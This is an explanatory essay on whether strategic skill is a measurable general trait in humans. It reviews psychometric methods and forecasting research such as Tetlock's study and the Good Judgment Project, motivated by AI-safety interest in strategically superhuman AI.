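# Is real-world strategic skill a measurable general trait in humans?

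## What would make strategic skill a general trait

Strategic skill is the ability to reach goals over time, against or among other agents and under uncertainty, by predicting, planning, persuading and adapting. People credit successful generals, heads of government and chief executives with it, and commonly speak as if a "great strategist" would do well in any of those jobs. This assumes that strategic skill is a general trait, meaning a lasting difference between people that shows in many different tasks, so that a high score in one predicts a high score in others. Psychologists have studied one candidate for such a trait, general intelligence, for more than a century. Their methods, and their disagreements about what those methods prove, are the best guide to what evidence we would need to show that strategic skill is a general trait.

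AI safety writers ask the question because some of them expect the decisive danger from AI to come when it surpasses people at strategy. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, for instance, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents. If human strategic skill is not one measurable trait, it is unclear on what scale an AI could be compared with people.

### Skill, success, rank and resources

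The other agents in the definition matter. Lawrence Freedman, a professor of war studies at King's College London, refuses to equate strategy with long-term planning "precisely because you're dealing with other wilful human beings" (interview in Prospect, *The art of creating power*, 2013). An engineer may plan a bridge ten years ahead, but no opponent is trying to defeat the plan. Strategy also takes more than outwitting an opponent. Freedman told an audience to think about how they would endure, to have empathy with allies and opponents, and to form coalitions (Carnegie Council talk, *Strategy*, 2013). A test of pure calculation would therefore miss much of the skill.

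Success differs from skill, because a commander can win when the other side runs out of fuel. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) even describes conditions under which higher performance indicates both more luck and lower expected merit. Reckless gamblers are a plausible example. They are common among both the biggest winners and the bankrupt, so they may make up a larger share of the top winners than of those just below.

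Reaching high office takes some strategic skill, but it also depends on seniority, family and patronage, and the skills needed to win a post may differ from those needed to do the job.

Resources are the hardest factor to separate from skill. The president of a large country gets more done than the mayor of a small town, regardless of which is the better strategist. Freedman's definition of strategy suggests a remedy, since it says good strategy gives "a better result than might have been expected" from the resources available at the start. On that view, a researcher should predict the result from the resources and credit the strategist only with the difference between the actual and predicted results. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, in a reply to a reader, counts resources as part of the capability. That may be a sensible way to define what to fear, but it measures power, which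 depends on the situation as much as on the person.

### Four tests

To show that strategic skill is a general trait, the evidence must pass four tests:

1. Differences between people's results must exceed what luck alone would produce.
2. The differences must persist over time.
3. Results in one field must correlate with the same people's results in other fields.
4. The skill must predict results beyond what general intelligence and knowledge of the field predict.

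Luck alone can produce large differences in leaders' records. Suppose 1,000 leaders with no skill each make ten decisions, and each decision has an even chance of turning out well. About one leader will get all ten right, and the leaders' success rates will have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A spread in real leaders' success rates is therefore evidence of skill only if it is wider than luck would produce.

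Persistent success rules out a lucky run, but it doesn't show that the leader is skilled, because an organization that did well last year tends to do well this year whoever leads it. Better evidence comes from tracking a person into a new setting. The best comes from a move to a new field, which can distinguish strategic skill from skill at retail or tank warfare.

A test for general strategic skill has to account for general intelligence, because intelligence alone could make people's results correlate across fields. If intelligence correlates 0.6 with results in business and 0.6 with results in politics, and nothing else connects the two, then results in the two fields will correlate 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) even if strategic skill is not a separate trait.

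### How a table of correlations yields a general factor

The model for a general trait is g, or general intelligence, the common factor behind the positive correlations among scores on different mental tests. Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who introduced the idea, tested how finely 24 children could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, and had three people grade their intelligence (*"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, 1904). Comparing the results for each sense with each person's grades gave nine correlations. If the senses had nothing to do with intelligence, about half of the correlations should have been between -0.09 and 0.09, and about half should have been negative. All nine were positive, with an average of 0.38 and a minimum of 0.25.

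The step from such a table to a factor is simple algebra. Assume that a person's score on each task is the sum of two parts, one from a common factor and one peculiar to the task. Call the correlation between a task and the factor its loading. The correlation between any two tasks is then the product of their loadings. Four tasks with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 must show these correlations:

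| | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Task 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Task 3 | | | 0.30 |

A researcher has only the table of correlations and must calculate the loadings from it. The loading of task 1, for example, is √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8. Four tasks also allow a check on the assumption of a single factor, which requires three products to be equal. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. If the products differed by more than sampling error, one factor would not be enough. For strategic skill, the tasks might be forecasting, negotiating, commanding troops and running a firm. The same people would have to be measured in each, and few careers supply such data.

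Even a perfect table of correlations shows only that the tasks share something, which may not be skill. Spearman gave the example of two people whose fortunes rise and fall together because they own shares in the same stock. An executive who goes into politics brings money, fame and contacts, and any of these could produce a correlation between success in business and success in politics.

Psychologists still dispute what g, the factor shared by scores on different mental tests, represents. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* contrasts two interpretations of a factor. It can be a common cause, as temperature is for the correlated readings of several mediocre thermometers, or it can be like an economic index, which summarizes many correlated figures but causes none of them. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*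 (2014), argue that g may be such an index. In their "mutualism" model, abilities such as memory, spatial ability and language help one another grow during childhood, and this alone makes the test scores correlate. Kovacs and Conway, in *Life Beyond "General Intelligence"*, also assume no general ability and treat IQ as an index of specific ones.

The decathlon shows that an index can measure something lasting even when people reach high scores in different ways. Athletes compete in ten events, and a table converts each result into points, which are added into one score. *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance* (Nguyen, Smoliga and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,668 decathlons by 1,007 athletes. A model given only each athlete's identity and age accounted for about three quarters of the variation in total scores that were not used to fit it. Yet of the period's record holders,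 one relied on jumping, another on sprinting, and a third on doing well in every event. In the model, a faster 100 metres went with a slower 1500 metres when age and the events in between were held fixed. Earlier studies disagree about such trade-offs, and some found that all ten events correlate positively among elite decathletes.

So a composite can be stable and predict well without a single "athleticism" underneath. A strategy score that added up forecasting, persuasion and planning might be useful in the same way, and van der Maas and colleagues hold that predictive value is the main reason to prefer one index over another. But the parts of an index are not interchangeable, so anyone who wanted the score would have to measure persuasion as well as forecasting. And because even unrelated scores can be added up, the composite would describe a general trait, in the sense used here, only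 if its parts correlated positively across people.

### What noise does to a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects lasting differences and not noise:

reliability = variance of lasting differences / (variance of lasting differences + variance of noise)

The reliability of a measure runs from 0 to 1. Spearman found that one school examination paper correlated 0.86 on average with another in the same subject, so such papers are a reliable measure. Leaders' records are unlikely to be nearly as reliable, because a school paper has many questions and a prime minister may face only one war.

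Low reliability pulls correlations towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give the standard formula, which goes back to Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If people's skill in business correlates 0.8 with their skill in government, and the record of their results in each field has a reliability of 0.3 (illustrative figures), the observed correlation between their business results and their later government results will be 0.8 × √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.24. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the records will appear to share only about 6 percent of their variation, even though the underlying skills share 64 percent.

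Weak correlations between noisy records therefore neither refute nor support a general trait by themselves. Hedge and colleagues show that the same observed correlation of 0.24 results from a true correlation of only 0.3 if both measures have a reliability of 0.8. Without the reliabilities, nobody can tell a weak true correlation from a stronger one measured with more noise.

Laboratory psychologists have met this problem under far better conditions, with hundreds of trials per person. They asked whether the ability to suppress a distracting response is one trait, using tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) collected a dozen publications in which correlations between the Stroop test and a similar test ranged from −0.05 to 0.23. Some researchers concluded that there is no single trait. But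 when Rouder and colleagues simulated data with realistic noise, a true correlation of 0.78 appeared as only 0.33. The usual correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. With a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected figures ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Even with that many trials, researchers could not tell whether suppression is one trait.

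Rouder and colleagues point out that adding people to a study reduces only the random scatter of the estimate, because the downward bias depends on the number of observations per person. A study of 10,000 leaders with two decisions each would therefore give a precise estimate that was much too low. Small samples are also a problem. Hedge and colleagues calculate that a study needs 133 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, and it would be hard to find that many who have led both an army and a large company.

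Measurement error can also make a trait appear where none exists. In the earlier case, where intelligence alone makes performance in business and politics correlate at 0.36, adjusting for true intelligence would reduce the correlation to zero. Adjusting for scores on an intelligence test with a reliability of 0.8 would leave a correlation of about 0.10, which a researcher could mistake for strategic skill.

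The claim that strategic skill is a general trait could still be refuted, but researchers would first need to establish the reliability of the records they compare. If two records each had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.64, and a large study that found 0.10 would be strong evidence against a general trait.

### What selection does to a correlation

Almost everyone whose strategic record is worth studying has already been through years of selection. This causes range restriction, which means that measured differences shrink when only people already selected for ability are compared. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* distinguishes direct restriction, where an employer selects on the test itself, from indirect restriction, where selection uses something correlated with the test. Restriction among political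 leaders is indirect, because parties promote people who have won before and don't give them a strategy test.

Selection lowers reliability too. Suppose that lasting differences in skill and noise have equal variance in the whole population, so that reliability is 0.5. If the standard deviation of skill is half as large among leaders and the noise is unchanged, the variance of skill falls to a quarter and reliability drops to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. *Pushing your luck* (2025) applies the same idea to sport as the "paradox of skill", in which luck may decide more of the results as the remaining athletes become more alike. Luck can therefore account for most of the differences in results among top performers even when skill decided who got there. The psychologist Cyril Burt, quoted in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance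 examination by how well it ranks the people it admitted.

Statisticians can correct for range restriction if they know how much less the selected group varies than the population. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, the correction roughly doubles the correlation when the group's standard deviation is half the population's, but few studies report the figures needed, so researchers often extrapolate. For heads of government, it is unclear whether the population is everyone who stood for office, everyone who considered it, or every adult. The correction also suits only questions about the wider population, so anyone asking whether today's top leaders differ from one another needs the uncorrected figure.

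Selection can reverse a correlation as well as shrink it. Nguyen and colleagues caution that athletes who excel in one or two events and do badly in the rest rarely appear in their data. A weak sprinter who does appear must be good at something else, which lowers the correlation between events. Similarly, a poor forecaster who became prime minister was probably unusually persuasive, so a study of prime ministers might find a negative correlation between forecasting and persuasion even if the correlation is positive in the population.

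### Three separate questions

Whether leaders differ in skill, whether the office matters, and whether strategy better than any human's would matter are three questions that have to be answered separately.

Studies of leaders usually estimate a leader effect, the part of the variation in an outcome that is due to differences between the people in charge. This effect can be close to zero even when the office has great power. If a country's parties always selected equally able and like-minded prime ministers, replacing one with another would change nothing, though each could start a war. Leaders can also differ widely in skill but have little influence on the outcome, as when a collapsing market ruins a dozen coal companies, however well each is run.

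The spread in skill among humans is also little guide to what is possible beyond the human range. The decathlon record is a little above 9,100 points. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an athlete who matched the best mark ever set within a decathlon in every event would score 10,669, and one who matched the world record in every event would score 12,676. Comparing athletes' totals with one another would not reveal that the scale extends that far. Similarly, a small leader effect among humans is compatible with large gains from a strategist beyond the human range. It is equally compatible with no gains at all, if chance and material limits decide most outcomes whatever anyone plans. Which is true depends on how strongly outcomes respond to decisions, which a ranking of leaders does not measure.

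## Expert political judgment and forecasting accuracy

Of all the parts of strategic skill, researchers can score prediction most easily. Many people can answer the same question, one person can answer hundreds, and the outcome is usually clear by a fixed date. Researchers can therefore test whether a forecaster's skill persists and generalizes, which is very hard to test in leaders.

Everyday predictions are too vague to measure forecasting skill. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and that a forecaster who is wrong can always argue that the event nearly happened or still will. Scoring requires numerical probabilities, deadlines and agreed outcomes.

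### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

Starting in the late 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting probability forecasts from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review on Jason Collins's blog. Each question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or growth might fall below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. Experts gave their probabilities by dividing ten points among the three outcomes.

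Some accounts of the study report about 28,000 predictions, and others report 82,361. The larger figure is almost certainly the number of probabilities, and the smaller one the number of answers. Each answer consisted of three probabilities, one for each possible outcome, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so events given a 10 percent chance should happen about 10 percent of the time. Discrimination is how well an expert gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who knows that incumbents win 60 percent of elections, and gives every incumbent a 60 percent chance, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

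He then compared the experts with several mechanical rivals. One was chance, nicknamed the "chimp", which gives each outcome a probability of one third. Others extrapolated the recent past of the case in question. The most elaborate were autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a variable from its own earlier values and those of related variables. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists these scores on a combined measure, where higher is better:

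| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Chance | −0.01 |
| Experts | 0.00 |
| Aggressive extrapolation | 0.025 |
| Cautious extrapolation | 0.035 |
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |

Even the best human forecasters struggled to predict more than 20 percent of the variability in outcomes, while the lag models averaged 47 percent.

In the book's data, the average expert did slightly better than chance, and experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters. The popular claim that experts did no better than chimps therefore understates their performance. Chance was also a hard baseline to beat. The review relays an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that the questions were hard and the answers limited to plausible ranges, so random guessing could not produce absurd predictions such as a million percent growth. A forecaster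 who assigns each of three outcomes a probability of one third also can't be overconfident. The experts were filling in a survey with little at stake and probably answered many questions without much thought.

None of this excuses the experts for forecasting less accurately than simple extrapolation did on the same questions. That comparison is more damaging because extrapolation requires no expertise.

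### Foxes, hedgehogs and dilettantes

Education, years of experience, access to classified information and political ideology did not predict which experts were more accurate. More famous experts were slightly less accurate. Style of thinking was the best predictor. Tetlock described it using Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. On the scale in the table, foxes scored about 0.015 and hedgehogs about −0.025, which is worse than chance. The best foxes' forecasts explained 20 percent of the variance in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7 percent.

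Foxes learned more than hedgehogs from unexpected events. Tetlock used experts' earlier answers to calculate how far they should revise their beliefs after such an event. Foxes made 59 percent of that revision and hedgehogs 19 percent. But foxes gave less consistent probabilities when Tetlock asked experts to consider many detailed scenarios in which Canada did or did not break up. The probabilities should have summed to 1, but they summed to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among foxes. Even after foxes had adjusted their answers to sum to 1, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs, so their advantage depended on how the question was asked.

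Tetlock also had experts forecast outside their own field, as "dilettantes". Overall, they were about as accurate there as in their own field. Foxes did better in their own field, but hedgehogs did worse in theirs, perhaps because they had more material for defending a favourite theory. The overall result suggests that accuracy depends little on specialist knowledge, as one would expect if forecasting were a general skill. It's weak evidence, though, because equal averages in two fields don't show that the same people did well in both.

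Pooling forecasts also makes individual differences matter less. The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out. An organization can therefore get good forecasts by pooling many people's judgments, even if it has not identified who forecasts well.

### The Brier score

Later studies mostly use the Brier score, which takes the difference between the probability of each outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), squares the differences and adds them up:

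Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + ...

A score of 0 is perfect, and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.50 whether or not the event happens.

Under this rule, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes that an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70 percent, 0.50 by saying 50 percent, and 0.60 by saying 100 percent. In general, saying q when the true probability is p adds 2(q − p)² to the expected score, which is zero only when q = p.

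The score also splits into parts that correspond to Tetlock's two qualities:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Variability depends only on how often the events happen, so it measures how difficult the questions are. For example, three forecasters might all sort 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out yes, into the same two groups of 50. In the more likely group, 40 turn out yes, and in the other, 10 do.

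| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Variability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The last two forecasters have the same knowledge, but the last one is overconfident. With slightly less knowledge, overconfidence can badly hurt a forecaster's score. If only 35 of the 50 likelier events had happened, and 15 of the others, claiming certainty would have scored 0.60, worse than giving every event a 50% chance.

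### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth, and required at least a bachelor's degree. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012, or whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by a certain date.

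*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and answered an average of 121 questions each. Their mean Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for spreading probability evenly over the outcomes. They favored the correct outcome on 75 percent of days, compared with 47 percent expected from chance. These results are compatible with Tetlock's more pessimistic ones, because his experts forecast up to five years ahead without revising, while these questions stayed open for about 109 days on average and people could update their answers as news arrived.

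Forecasters differed in accuracy, and the differences lasted. Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when the typical person had attempted only 15 of them. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy over the rest of the two years. People who did well on one kind of question also tended to do well on others, across world regions, question formats and lengths of time, and a single factor captured much of the variation. These results suggest that accuracy is a general trait within political forecasting.

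Over about 121 questions, the scores had an internal consistency (a common estimate of reliability) of 0.88. If the questions are roughly interchangeable, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.06 for one question, 0.38 for ten, and 0.86 for 100. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a Good Judgment Project participant, similarly estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. Few presidents or generals leave a record of 100 comparable decisions.

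Data from a later IARPA tournament provide a rough check on this arithmetic. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, split each season's questions into an earlier and a later half and correlated people's accuracy in the two. In the first season, when participants answered about 14 questions each, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40. In the second, when they answered about 55, it was 0.54 on the simplest measure of accuracy and 0.60 on one that adjusted for timing. The formula, applied to the Good Judgment Project's reliability, would predict about 0.30 for the first season and 0.62 for the second. The participants also differed, with volunteers in the first season and paid workers in the second, but the length of the record explains most of the gap between the two seasons' correlations.

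Even a good forecaster with a long record can score badly on a single question. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent and lowered their estimates as the months passed without one. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

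### Superforecasters and regression to the mean

After the first year, the project put its top 2 percent, 60 people it called superforecasters, into five elite teams of 12. If they had reached the top by luck, their second-year scores should have moved back towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found no sign of this. On questions open for at least a month, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, while untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 and 0.26. Superforecasters were therefore about as accurate in a question's first week as the untrained people were in its last.

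This is impressive, but it doesn't rule out luck in the original rankings. The project changed the superforecasters' circumstances when it retested them. They got a flattering title and 11 talented colleagues, and they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. All 60 joined elite teams, so there was no group of equally successful forecasters working in ordinary conditions to compare them with. Better teamwork and harder work could have hidden a drop in their performance.

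Figures for the whole Good Judgment Project suggest that accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next, and that roughly 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65, only about a quarter of one year's top 2 percent should finish in the top 2 percent again. Since 70 percent is much higher than that, either the project used a looser standard for keeping the title or putting superforecasters in elite teams helped them a great deal.

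The 0.65 also partly reflects forecasters' circumstances rather than lasting differences between them. Many stayed in the same experimental group for both years, so someone in a good team kept that advantage. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, another of the project's papers, concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". That seems right, but nobody has cleanly measured how much each part contributes.

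Claims that superforecasters outdo professional experts need more caution. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited one such result to "superforecasters", but later credited it to the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts. A statistical method that pools hundreds of answers can beat an expert even if no single contributor would.

### What goes with accuracy

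Mellers, Stone and colleagues measured their 743 forecasters' abilities, thinking styles and habits. The correlations with accuracy, with signs arranged so that positive means more accurate, were:

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 |
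| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Rating oneself a fox | 0.09 |

Forecasters' existing traits (intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness) together explained about 10 percent of the variation in accuracy. Training and teams explained about 12 percent, and the habits of updating forecasts and deliberating explained about 29 percent. All these factors together explained 41 percent.

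Training and teamwork are the best-supported causes of forecasting accuracy, because the project assigned people to them at random. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Its benefit lasted all year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) later tested this kind of training over four years of tournaments. A 45-minute lesson would not normally change a trait, so some of the difference between good and bad forecasters is technique that anyone can learn.

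Frequent updating correlates most strongly with accuracy, but it is the predictor least related to foresight, because a person who revises a forecast every week benefits from each week's news. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared. Such diligence would help a strategist, but it is different from seeing further ahead than others who have the same information.

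The correlation between intelligence and forecasting accuracy is surprisingly low, even after correcting for measurement error. Scores on a short form of Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns, correlated 0.23 with accuracy. The reliability of the matrices was 0.71 and that of the accuracy scores 0.88, so correcting for attenuation raises the correlation only to about 0.29, or 8 percent of the variation in accuracy. Range restriction is a bigger concern, because the forecasters did better on the matrices than first-year students at the University of Toronto, and about as well as MIT students on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Intelligence would probably matter more in the general population. Its correlation with accuracy also fell with practice, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

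The fox result did not hold up well in the tournament, where accuracy had a correlation of only 0.09 with calling oneself a fox, a much weaker relationship than in Tetlock's study. However, the tournament measured thinking style with a single self-rating, which is likely to be noisy. The volunteers were also mostly keen amateurs, so there may have been few real hedgehogs among them.

Himmelstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in the later tournament. Traits and background, including education, explained 14 percent of the differences between forecasters in the first season and 11 percent in the second. Once about 20 questions had closed, a person's record in the tournament predicted future accuracy better than all the tests. At first, the number of forecasts the person had made was the useful part of that record, and past accuracy became more informative only after 40 questions. Once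 80 questions had closed, their best model explained 57 percent of the differences in accuracy on the remaining questions.

### A one-hour test

Forecasting questions can take months to close, so psychologists have looked for faster ways to identify good forecasters. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes a method that tailors the choice of tests to each forecaster, and these tests predicted accuracy in two separate groups. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper led by Mark Himmelstein, describes a one-hour test whose scores explain 75 percent of the variance in how accurately people forecast a wide variety of events.

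That is far more than the 10 to 14 percent that traits explained in the tournaments, but the comparison favors the new test because it includes real forecasting questions as well as puzzles, so it partly uses forecasting to predict forecasting. According to the project participant's post, an earlier version explained over 60 percent of the variance, of which the puzzles alone could explain about 40 percent.

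Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, describe how the forecasting part works. Their data came from 1,194 people and 32 questions about quantities such as prices. Each person gave five numbers marking out a range of possible values, from low to high. The model then assumes that a person's errors on a question have this spread:

spread of errors = difficulty of the question / e^(a × ability)

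Here *a* is how strongly the question separates good forecasters from bad. If *a* is 0.5, someone one standard deviation above average makes errors about 40 percent smaller than an average person's. The model assumes each person has only one ability, so a good fit would make a single forecasting trait plausible without proving it.

The test bears on whether forecasting skill is more than general intelligence. Sensitivity to base rates (how often something happens in general) and skill at revising probabilities in light of evidence both predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for traditional intelligence measures. Noise in the intelligence tests could explain some of this result, but the modest correlations from the tournaments also suggest that forecasting skill is more than general intelligence.

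The test is less good at identifying the very best forecasters. Two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. In the post, the participant notes that the earlier version was better at singling out the worst forecasters than the elite, and suggests that none of its measures may capture what separates the best from the merely competent. This is discouraging for research on extreme strategic ability, which most needs accurate measurement at the top of the scale.

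### Officials who should know better

Senior national security officials should be better calibrated than the public if their careers select for good judgment about uncertainty or teach it. Friedman (2025) tested this in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* with 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending the kind of staff college that officers normally complete on reaching the rank of colonel. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

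When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.56 on the scale used here (Friedman's scores are half as large because they count only one of the two outcomes), and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but overconfidence cancelled its benefit, as with the forecaster above who claimed certainty and scored 0.60.

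In one comparison, members of the public recruited online were about as overconfident as the officials. A two-minute briefing on earlier participants' mistakes improved the average score from 0.58 to 0.55 (lower is better). This was a real gain, but the score was still worse than if participants had answered 50% to every question.

Officials take more care over real decisions than over a classroom survey, and Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition. He cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who studied 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made as part of their work and found the analysts underconfident. But Friedman's officials were even more overconfident about the future than about present facts. His study measures how officials do on average, not how much they differ, so it isn't evidence against forecasting skill as a trait. It does show that high rank is poor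 evidence of forecasting skill.

### Longer horizons

Strategy often concerns years or decades, but most of the good evidence on forecasting covers months. In the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, no question stayed open for longer than 418 days. Even within that window, accuracy fell quickly as forecasters looked further ahead. Superforecasters' error scores were more than three times as high in a question's first week as in its last.

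The evidence on longer-range forecasts is limited. Tetlock's experts forecast up to five years ahead and barely beat chance. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) examined old forecasts, up to 25 years ahead, about matters that change slowly. Specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists, but had no such advantage on changes to national borders. Long-range skill may therefore be limited to some subjects, which would be evidence against a general trait.

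Long-range forecasting skill is also hard to measure reliably, and more effort won't soon change that, because a forecaster may die before questions about the next 20 years can be scored. Answering 100 questions about the next quarter, by contrast, produces a usable record within a year. The CIA's *Limits of Prediction* also describes breaks in trends as a limit on forecasting that cannot be overcome, and great strategists win their reputations largely during such breaks.

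### From predicting to acting

Forecasting and strategy overlap, because choosing well between two plans requires judging where each would lead. The tournaments included some questions of roughly this form. For example, forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would detonate another nuclear device if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee did not. People who were accurate on other kinds of question tended to be accurate on these conditional ones too.

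But the forecaster did not control the committee's decision, and only the half of such a question that matches the decision can ever be scored. If the committee adds names, nobody learns what North Korea would have done otherwise. The unscored half matters most for a strategist because it describes what the rejected plan would have achieved.

Tournaments also give participants the questions. According to an accompanying AI Impacts post, IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 percent. A strategist has to notice which question needs asking, and may win by thinking of a move nobody else had considered.

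The Brier score weights errors very differently from how a decision-maker should. Suppose that putting troops on alert means a loss of 1 unit and a surprise attack on unready troops means a loss of 100, so an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack exceeds 1 percent. An adviser who says 0.5 percent when the true chance is 3 percent adds only 0.00125 to the expected Brier score, but leads the commander to skip a needed alert. An adviser who says 60 percent when the true chance is 90 percent adds 0.18, which is 144 times as much, but the commander orders the alert either way. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasters knew errors in either direction were penalized equally, while real analysts become readier to raise the alarm when a miss would do great harm.

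The score is even less suitable as a measure of strategic skill when forecasters can influence the outcome. A president who thinks war is 50 percent likely can expect a score of 0.50, but could get a perfect score of zero by forecasting war with certainty and then starting it. Tournaments avoid this problem by using questions about events that forecasters can't affect, so they don't measure the ability to shape events, which strategists need.

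Forecasting accuracy is also harder to interpret when an opponent can respond to the forecast. If an analyst correctly predicts an attack through a mountain pass and the defender reinforces the pass, the attacker may give up or go elsewhere. The forecast then counts as a miss, even though it was highly valuable to the defender. Greece's creditors are hard to predict too, but they don't change their behavior to make the forecast wrong.

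Confidence may also help leaders more than it helps forecasters. Forecasters in a tournament score best by saying 60 percent when that is the true probability, but allies and voters may prefer to hear 90. Tetlock's hedgehogs could argue that their real aim was political influence, and famous experts were slightly less accurate, which suggests that audiences don't select for accuracy. A skilled leader might believe 60 percent and say 90, but this takes both accurate judgment and the ability to project confidence, and Brier scores measure only the first.

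A Forecasting Research Institute report of July 2026 found that AI models forecast as accurately as superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) re-examines this finding for questions that already have a market price. How much such a result should worry anyone depends on whether accurate forecasters, human or artificial, are also good at getting their way.

The forecasting tournaments do not show whether accurate forecasters are also better at bargaining, building coalitions or outmanoeuvring a rival. They recorded participants' reasoning ability, knowledge, thinking style and effort, but not their success at those tasks. With forecasting records as long as the superforecasters', even a fairly noisy measure of that success would be enough to start estimating its correlation with forecasting accuracy.

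## How to tell skill from luck in national leaders and sports coaches

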